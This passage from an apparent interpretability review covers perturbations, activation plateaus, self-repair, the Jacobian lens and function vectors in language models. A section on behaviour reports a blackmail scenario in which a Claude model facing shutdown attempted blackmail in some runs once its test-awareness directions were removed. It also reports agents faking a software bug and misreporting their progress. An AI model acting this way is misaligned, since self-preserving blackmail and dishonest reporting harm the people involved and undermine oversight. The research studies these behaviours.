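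However, the score doesn't account for the size of the change. Most late layers add less than early ones relative to the length of the stream, so skipping a late layer is a smaller perturbation. Later layers may therefore be more sensitive than the results suggest.

The pattern was also weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the early layers made little use of what previous layers had computed at earlier positions, and the model started to combine information across the text only at about layer 40. So even when many layers remain after a perturbation, the next few can do little with it.

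### The same vector in a growing stream

The residual stream's norm (length) grows with depth because every sublayer adds to the stream and the additions only partly cancel. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer. At that rate, a fixed vector that starts at 10 per cent of the stream's length is 2.7 per cent of it thirty layers later. Csordás and colleagues also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer's contribution, as a share of the stream, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

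The growth matters because each sublayer normalises the stream before using it. Let $r_\ell$ be the root mean square of the stream's entries at the source layer and $r_L$ the same quantity at the end. For a small push $\delta$, and ignoring its effect on $r_\ell$ and $r_L$ themselves,

$$\text{signal to the next sublayer} \propto \frac{\delta}{r_\ell}, \qquad \text{direct effect on the logits} = \frac{W_U G\,\delta}{r_L}$$

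where $G$ again holds the learned scales of the final normalisation. The direct effect has the same divisor wherever the push enters, but the signal to the next sublayer gets weaker as the source layer gets later. A researcher who compares layers has to choose what to hold constant:

| | Vector of fixed length | Vector at a fixed share of the stream's length |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to the next sublayer | weaker at later source layers | the same at every source layer |
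| Direct effect on the logits | the same at every source layer | stronger at later source layers |

With either choice, the direct effect grows relative to the next sublayer's signal as the source layer gets later. So norm growth, like the smaller number of remaining layers, is a reason to expect late perturbations to act on tokens.

Comparing layers using a vector of fixed length confounds depth with the vector's size relative to the residual stream, which tends to grow with depth. A vector that badly disrupts the model at layer 5 may be too small to matter at layer 25, even if both layers use the same feature. Gao and colleagues used one length at all four depths in their test of letters against meanings. The stream's growth can't easily explain why the letter effect was larger at 75 per cent depth than at the midpoint, because the vector would have been a smaller share of the stream at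 the later depth. But it may partly explain why the meaning effect was larger at the midpoint, where the same vector was a larger share of the stream. Testing several lengths at each depth would show whether the switch from meaning to letter remains. Sinii and colleagues partly avoided the problem because training set the length of each layer's vector separately.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

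Relative size matters even more if small pushes have no effect on the model. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, 2024) reported early evidence of this. Heimersheim and Mendel took the stream of GPT-2 Small just after the first layer, at the last position of a ten-token text, and turned it towards random directions while keeping its length constant. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

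The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This *plateau* is wide, since at 40 degrees the vector has moved by $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ of its own length. There was no plateau when Heimersheim and Mendel started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. They had predicted plateaus because a model that stores many features in overlapping directions needs some way to suppress the noise from features slightly disturbing each other. A commenter objected that the results would follow even without overlapping features, as long as the model worked correctly and represented features as directions. Plateaus are therefore weak evidence for overlapping features, although they are relevant to steering.

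Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation towards another instead of in a random direction. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Let $A$ and $B$ be a pair's activations after the first layer at the last token. They replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final residual stream moved.

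For dissimilar prompts, the stream hardly moved at first, then jumped somewhere in the middle and hardly moved again. Two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line. In 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jump was sharper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families, and it sharpened during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families but not in Google's Gemma. Starting after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

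A later study, *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (2025), tested directly whether the number of layers was responsible. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, it varied the layer where the interpolation took place and the layer where the researchers recorded the result. The more layers there were between these two points, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the jump. Early and late layers both sharpened the curve, but early layers did so more.

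An imaginary layer shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the position between two reference activations, 0 at the first and 1 at the second, and suppose each layer changes $t$ to $3t^2 - 2t^3$. This pulls every point slightly towards the nearer end:

| Layers passed | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.45 | Start at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
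| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

After one layer, the output still follows the input closely. After eight layers, changing the input from 0.30 to 0.45 has no visible effect, while a smaller change from 0.45 to 0.55 has the largest effect possible.

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come mostly from the MLPs. When the researchers held each MLP's output at its average over all the interpolation steps, the plateaus disappeared, but doing the same to attention made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the jump, so a Jacobian computed in the middle of a plateau would largely miss the jump.

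Plateaus complicate the logit test for abstract action. The same vector could push the activation across a boundary in one context and leave it on a plateau in another, so its effect would vary with context even if it represented nothing in particular. To show that a vector represents France, one would also have to check that it makes the right tokens for France more likely in each context.

### Which directions have the largest effect?

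Heimersheim and Mendel also found that a push towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output sooner than a push towards a random one. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions, since the difference between two real activations should contain many of the model's features. Heimersheim has since lost confidence in that result because of his later work with Lee.

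The problem was the choice of directions. A push from the current activation $x$ towards a target $y$ goes in the direction $y - x$, which contains $-x$, so it removes part of what the model has already computed, whatever $y$ is. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared this direction with the difference between two unrelated activations, $y_1 - y_2$, which doesn't contain $-x$. They pushed the residual stream at the input of layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, at every position in about two million tokens of web text, by lengths from 0 to 101. Two real activations at that layer are 81.6 apart on average, so the longest pushes moved the activation further than replacing it with another real one typically would.

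Directions that contained $-x$ had a larger effect. Without $-x$, the effect of differences between real activations was only slightly larger than that of differences between random vectors with the same covariance. Both had a much larger effect than *isotropic* random vectors, which are equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, and much of an isotropic vector's length lies along dimensions where they vary little.

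SAE feature directions also had more effect than isotropic ones. They had more or less effect than the covariance-matched vectors depending on the SAE, and features from SAEs that use fewer features at a time had larger effects. So directions of equal length differ greatly in their effect, but the network can be much more sensitive to a direction than to an isotropic one even if that direction doesn't correspond to a single feature.

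*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) studied the same question by building artificial activations out of SAE features. Matching the statistics and geometry of real activations made the artificial ones behave more realistically, but they still lacked plateaus. Apparently real activations have some structure that a plain sum of SAE features misses, and that structure may also affect how the model responds when a researcher adds a feature to a real activation.

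### Layers that undo a change

Later layers can also counteract a perturbation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer often compensated. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, the MLPs may lower its score less, so the final prediction changes less than it otherwise would.

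Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of this *self-repair* to the final normalisation and part to small sets of neurons that oppose an earlier attention head. The normalisation can help because an ablation often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation.

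Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposing components don't react to the ablation at all. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they set their activation to

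$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(a' - a\big)$$

where $a$ is the neuron's normal activation, $a'$ is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and $m$ is the midpoint of the two. A dose $\lambda = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, $\lambda = 0$ removes the difference between true and false, and $\lambda = -1$ swaps one for the other.

Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 directions that the core could influence contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Within the natural range from $-1$ to $1$, the contribution of 68 directions was roughly linear in the dose, with a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call *counterweights* because they opposed the correct verdict more strongly when the core was at full strength than when it was weak. Ablating the core weakens this opposition, which looks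 like repair although nothing new has switched on. Changes in the final normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked.

The lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is good evidence for a smooth response within the natural range, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The study covers true-or-false verdicts and one older task in GPT-2 Small, where seven attention heads were also counterweights.

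The experiments that found a smooth response and those that found plateaus changed different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons that the model relies on for the task. The plateau experiments changed the whole residual stream near the start of the network, where most random directions may have little to do with the output.

Layers also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream during ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous one's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect appeared during pretraining and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's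 Phi.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, researchers multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by different factors. Between 0 and 2, the next layer opposed the contribution more strongly as it grew, roughly in proportion. Beyond 2, this opposition began to weaken. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network.

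The correction is selective. If $J$ is the Jacobian of what one layer adds, and $q$ is a unit eigenvector of $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a small push along $q$ leaves the layer as

$$q + Jq = (1 + \lambda)\,q + w, \qquad w \perp q$$

For the strongest directions in the earlier layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. The layer removes the first group almost completely and makes the second about one and a half times as large. The information in the first group may still survive as $w$. An output direction at a later layer could then look nothing like the input direction that caused it, as may be the case for the mathematics vectors of Sinii and colleagues.

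This correction probably does not cause the plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it, and Gemma shows the correction but not the same stable regions.

### Does a lasting effect make a direction meaningful?

DCT uses a deep stretch of layers on the assumption that random perturbations fade and that lasting ones follow directions the model uses. The plateaus support the first assumption. The second is less secure, because covariance-matched random vectors affected GPT-2 about as much as differences between real activations did, even though nobody had chosen those vectors to represent anything.

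A lasting effect is therefore good evidence that later layers respond to a direction, but not that they treat it as a concept. Seeing the expected change in behaviour isn't enough either. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 modifications, or "lesions", that give a model's answers a chosen language impairment. Removing a lesion's own direction from the stream after every layer undid the lesion, but removing a random direction also undid most of the lesions. The removal also damaged the language of intact models, so the impairment may have disappeared only because the removal disrupted something else.

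A similar objection applies to large steering vectors, which may push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Patrawala and colleagues note that other researchers have had to amplify SAE features up to ten times their highest natural activation before steering worked well. They suggest, but have not tested, that the vector may have to overcome the next layer's correction. The model may also be behaving oddly because its activations are so unusual. Heimersheim and Mendel raised this possibility about their own experiment, and their artificial activations are a reason to take it seriously, because an unusual state without a plateau around it can respond to almost any further push, including a meaningless one.

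Ablation can also move the model well outside its normal range, even though it seems only to remove information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting the activation to zero for a true statement is a dose of −4, far past the −1 that would make the statement look false.

A difference-in-means vector has a natural scale, because adding it once moves the average activation of one set of prompts to the average of the other. Larger multiples go beyond both averages, so an effect that appears only at five times that strength is little evidence of how the model normally uses the direction. DCT's vectors have no such scale, so a fairer test would compare each one with covariance-matched random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and on the same prompts.

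## Does a direction named by a word act on that word?

You can't tell what a perturbed direction stands for from the size of the perturbation's effect. One way to find out is to name the direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, names directions inside Claude models after tokens in the models' vocabulary. Each direction is named after the token that a push along it makes more likely, now or later in the text, on average over many contexts. Although the names are based on effects on single tokens, changing the "spider" direction can also change how many legs the model says an animal has, in a sentence that never mentions spiders.

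### How the Jacobian lens assigns a name

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, averages the derivatives of all these changes:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

Gurnee and colleagues took the average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to what models see in pretraining. This gives one square matrix per layer. Reading an activation $h$ then takes a single step in place of all the remaining layers:

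$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

The top-ranked tokens are words that the activation typically makes the model more likely to output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the derivatives stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

The row of $W_U J_\ell$ for token $s$ is that token's *J-lens vector* $v_s$, which researchers can use as an input direction. Ignoring normalisation, adding a small amount $\alpha v_s$ to the stream changes the logit of any token $r$ by $\alpha\,(v_r\cdot v_s)$ on average. So adding the "spider" vector raises the logit of "spider" and of every other token whose vector points in a similar direction.

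An average can also differ a great deal from what happens in any one context. Suppose that a direction raises the logits of four tokens by these made-up amounts:

| Context | Paris | French | euro | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| question about a capital | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| question about a language | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| question about a currency | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| story about a holiday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
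| average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The J-lens would name this direction "France", even though in three of the four contexts the direction has a larger effect on some other token. A direction named by a word may therefore act on that token or on an abstract feature, and we can find out which only by intervening.

### Two older lenses

The logit lens replaces $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. The *tuned lens* instead learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, trained so that applying the unembedding to $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It comes from the 2023 paper that criticised the logit lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

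This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output but less good at showing the steps before it. On a prompt that required the model to identify a planet as Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens gave "color" in fairly early layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below about 58 per cent of the network's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent onwards. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which does not depend on the text.

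On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens recovered that step more often than the other two methods. Ablating its directions also changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating theirs on the two-step factual questions. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. So the directions that best predict a model's output are not the ones that matter most for computing it. The J-lens beat the other two methods even when averaged over as few as 10 sequences, and holding attention patterns fixed or counting only future tokens made little difference.

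### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. To pick out a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* at a layer as all sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

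They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more vectors typically improved the fit no more than adding random ones. Even then, the J-lens vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random vectors explained.

Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Sonnet 4.5 had processed only the word "shark" in a list, the readings already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared in the readings within the first few items, including words the model had not yet processed. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the readings at any time, and one or two in any single layer. An active "whale" direction may therefore be one part of a representation of sea animals.

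### Swapping one word for another

The main test exchanges two words. Put the J-lens vectors for the original word and its replacement side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\;\,v_r]$. Then $c = V^{+}h$ gives the activation's coordinates along the two vectors, and the intervention exchanges them:

$$h' = h + V\,(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer that the animal is a spider before it can answer "8". When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the vector for "ant" and left everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged, the answer changed to "6".

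Swapping a planned rhyme has a similar effect. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" appeared among the model's J-lens readings at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In a Chinese prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

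Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps might still be acting on the answer tokens. If $v_{\text{spider}}$ overlaps with $v_8$ and $v_{\text{ant}}$ with $v_6$, replacing the animal also replaces some of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared these swaps with direct swaps of the answers at different depths. If the animal swap worked only through its overlap with the answer, both kinds of swap should work in the same layers. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that later layers use "ant" to retrieve the number of legs.

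An arithmetic example supports the same conclusion more directly. To evaluate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model forms 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A fixed list of tokens associated with 63 could hardly produce both answers. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

Swaps like the one from France to China worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, adds that swapping France for China also changed the answer about currency to "yuan".

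Most failures occurred when the original word's vector had little similarity to the stream before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. The success with 21 and 42 shows that at least some numbers can be swapped, though that was in a different kind of task.

### The same word at different depths

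The clearest evidence that a named direction can do more than promote its word comes from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 had to either name an implied concept or avoid it. For example, after a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, the model had to name either the country described or a different one. On 63 such items that the model normally got right, the researchers ablated the implied concept's J-lens vector in an early or a late part of the middle layers.

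| Depth of the ablation | When asked to name the concept | When asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | almost no change | about five times as many failures |
| 75–92% | less likely to say it | even less likely to say it |

In the later layers, the "France" vector promotes "France", as its name suggests. In the earlier layers, removing it makes the model more likely to say "France" when it shouldn't, so the model seems to use the vector there to keep the word out of its answer. Removing the same amount of the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. The vectors removed in the earlier and later layers differ, since each layer has its own $J_\ell$, but both are named "France".

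This fits a broader change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three bands:

| Depth | Typical J-lens readings |
|---|---|
| up to about 38% | mostly noise |
| about 38–92% | concepts that often persist over several tokens |
| above about 92% | the next token |

The boundaries are based on several measurements at 25 evenly spaced layers. One was how often the top J-lens token stayed the same at nearby positions. This was close to chance in the first third of the network, high in the middle and low again at the end. The rate at which the readings matched the model's next token rose slowly through the middle band and then jumped in the last few layers.

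The boundaries between the bands are less firm than the table suggests. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no principled definition separating the middle band from the last, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle. This may be why Gao and colleagues saw steering vectors follow answer letters at 75 per cent of the depth, well before the final band. The noise in the first third could mean that early layers hold no concepts ready to be put into words, or that a linear map from those layers fails to find them.

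If other models have the same bands, DCT's usual target, layer 20 of 32, is in the middle band, but its target in the larger model, layer 20 of 64, is just before that band. An output direction in the larger model's target layer might be abstract but have no readable J-lens name.

### Mixing two countries

One experiment looked for the start of the middle band without relying on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two:

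$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for country B towards its value for country A.

In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38 per cent of the network's depth onward, it stayed near one country as $\alpha$ changed, then switched abruptly to the other. At the most ambiguous mixture, activations in these later layers were mostly close to one of the two countries, with few in between. The part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors switched somewhat more sharply than the rest, and its switch became sharp earlier in the network.

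In the plateau experiments in GPT-2 Large, jumps became sharper the more layers an activation passed through. This suggests a simpler explanation, in which sharpening accumulates steadily over layers and no special band is needed. In Claude, however, the jump sharpened mostly between about 21 and 42 per cent of the depth and changed little after that, which steady accumulation would not predict.

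The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache pressed for an experiment of this kind. They helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study, in which information enters a shared "global workspace" all at once or not at all. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they originally objected that the study had not shown this all-or-nothing entry. They had proposed gradually strengthening a stimulus, such as by raising an image's contrast, to see whether the J-space switched on at a threshold. They accept that the added results point to a system with limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of humans.

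### A word that appears only when asked for

Adding a word's direction can also make a model say that word only when the answer calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it noticed. They began its answer with a claim to have detected one. Without an injection, the model's most likely continuation was "elephant". When they added the "lightning" vector throughout the user's message, the model reported lightning. It also correctly reported most of the other concepts they tried. The injection did not make the model say "lightning" earlier in its answer.

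The word did not come up earlier, though we might expect it to if the vector boosted it regardless of context. But the researchers added the vector only to the user's message, so it could affect the answer only through attention. The result shows that the effect on the word can be delayed until a relevant question is asked. It doesn't rule out that the same vector would boost "lightning" if added at the position where the model is about to generate its answer.

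A follow-up experiment identified part of the route. The researchers looked for attention heads whose weights copy J-lens vectors strongly and faithfully from one position to another. When they switched off the top 1 per cent, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5 per cent of positions.

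### Tasks that a swap leaves alone

A word can be active in the J-space during a task without affecting the result. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" direction across the tokens of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all these tasks.

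Other information enters the J-space only when the model is asked about it. To continue a passage with fixed line lengths, a model has to track the number of characters in each line. When the model was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared among the readings, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

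So the model can use one representation to continue text and another to answer questions about that text. A direction in the second representation may not affect the first, whatever the direction is called.

A wider test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of middle layers. It spared the vectors of tokens the model was already likely to say next, so that the ablation would target reasoning more than output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero, but the ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps could replace those missing from the J-space.

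### When removing words changes behaviour

Some of the named directions affect decisions. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model normally recognises the scenario as artificial, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-lens vectors for about thirty words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

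The ablation may have removed an abstract recognition that the situation was staged, or it may have worked by changing which tokens the model wrote. The model reasons in writing before it acts, so if the ablation made it less likely to write "this is a test", the rest of its reasoning would follow from a different opening. Adding the word "To" to a mathematics prompt had a large effect in a similar way. Ablating the vectors while keeping the written reasoning fixed could distinguish between the two explanations.

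In another experiment, where the reasoning was less visible, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when a user interrupts a task and asks for one. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

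The model wrote no separate reflection here, so the words seem to have influenced the report without first appearing in a reflection. But an honest report could itself begin with a word such as "honestly", which the ablation would also discourage. On a second test, which used role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive, ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

### How much of a concept has a name?

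J-lens vectors explain little of the variance in activations, so they could also have little influence on the output. To measure this influence, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens and split each one into its J-space component and the remainder.

For the first test, the researchers built a vector for each concept by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They used this component and the remainder of the vector in a task where the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. For the second test, they built vectors for the unspoken concepts in 90 two-step questions, and the J-space component accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

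| What they swapped | Naming: new item among the top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| the J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| the remainder, with the relevant J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the researchers scaled all perturbations to the same length. The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answer mostly through a J-space representation of the concept, which later layers create from the remainder.

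The J-space component scores high in the naming task partly because the lens selects directions by their average effect on output tokens, and the test measures an output token. Similarly, a small part of Gao and colleagues' steering vectors carried nearly all of the effect on answer letters partly because they had selected that part using the gradients of those letters' logits. The two-step result is more informative because the lens selected the "spider" direction for its effect on "spider", while the test measures its effect on "6".

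The weights of the later layers provide some further support. When Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP, J-lens vectors in the middle band produced up to about ten times as much output as isotropic random ones. The output weights of the previous layer's neurons, which also come from the model, produced no more output than random directions. In normal operation an MLP receives a whole activation, so its response to a single direction is only a rough guide to that direction's usual effect.

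### Which directions the lens misses

The lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for "blackmail" if the vocabulary splits that word into "black" and "mail". The *template lens* instead averages the activations just before the model would say a given word, subtracts the average over other words and corrects for the covariance of the activations. Using its vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of the two names did not. However, the template lens needs a list of words chosen in advance and, like the tuned lens, tends to skip ahead to the answer.

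Even the right words may not be enough, because a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some readings make no sense to a human reader. For one SAE feature, though, the J-lens reading was more informative than the texts that activated the feature. The texts were technical prose on subjects such as neutron capture, but the reading was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing the feature reduced how often the model called the blackmail scenario a test, from 28 of 50 runs to 10.

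All the main experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic has released code for the method and helped set up an online demonstration on open models. Researchers elsewhere have repeated some of the experiments on open models, including Qwen 3.6 27B. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited replies, includes one such replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

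A more basic limit is that the J-lens averages over contexts. Suppose a direction reverses the answer to a question, raising "yes" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowering it by 3 in the other half. Its average effect on "yes" is zero, so the lens gives it no name, although it acts strongly in every context. The derivatives also describe only small pushes, so the lens would miss a direction that has no effect until it crosses a threshold. The J-lens thus favours directions with a consistent effect on some token and may overlook those whose effect depends most on context, possibly including function vectors.

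## Can a direction steer a model without favouring readable tokens?

A researcher can get an antonym from a language model by listing a few examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small", and ending the prompt with "clean:". The model infers the task from the examples, in what is called *in-context learning*. A *function vector* makes the model do the same task without examples. Since the right answer depends on the word, the vector can't work by favouring one answer. It might favour a whole class of words, or it might favour no recognisable words, with later layers computing the answer.

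### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model. When they added this average to prompts that contained a new word and no examples, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently studied similar vectors taken from a whole layer, which they called *task vectors*.

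A whole layer contains much besides the task, so Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, $\bar a_h^t$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. After averaging this rise over many tasks, they kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest scores. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

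$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^t$$

In GPT-J, this set contains 10 of the model's 448 heads. Adding the vectors at layer 9 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, while adding whole-layer averages raised it only to 9.5 per cent. These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J wrote the antonym within five tokens in 67.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the vector.

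The vectors lose most of their effect when added at late layers. This is good evidence that they work indirectly, because the direct effect of a fixed-length vector barely depends on the layer at which it is added.

### Rebuilding a vector from its tokens

Todd and colleagues then applied the logit lens to each function vector, which gives a probability distribution $Q$ over tokens. To test whether the favoured tokens explain the vector's effect, they kept the top $k$ tokens of $Q$ and searched for a new vector with the same reading:

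$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v\ \text{CE}\big(Q_k,\ D(v)\big)$$

Here $Q_k$ is the shortened distribution, $D(v)$ is the lens reading of $v$, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. They used the new vectors in GPT-J in place of the originals, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Some of the top tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
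|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, negate | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | nonsense fragments | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
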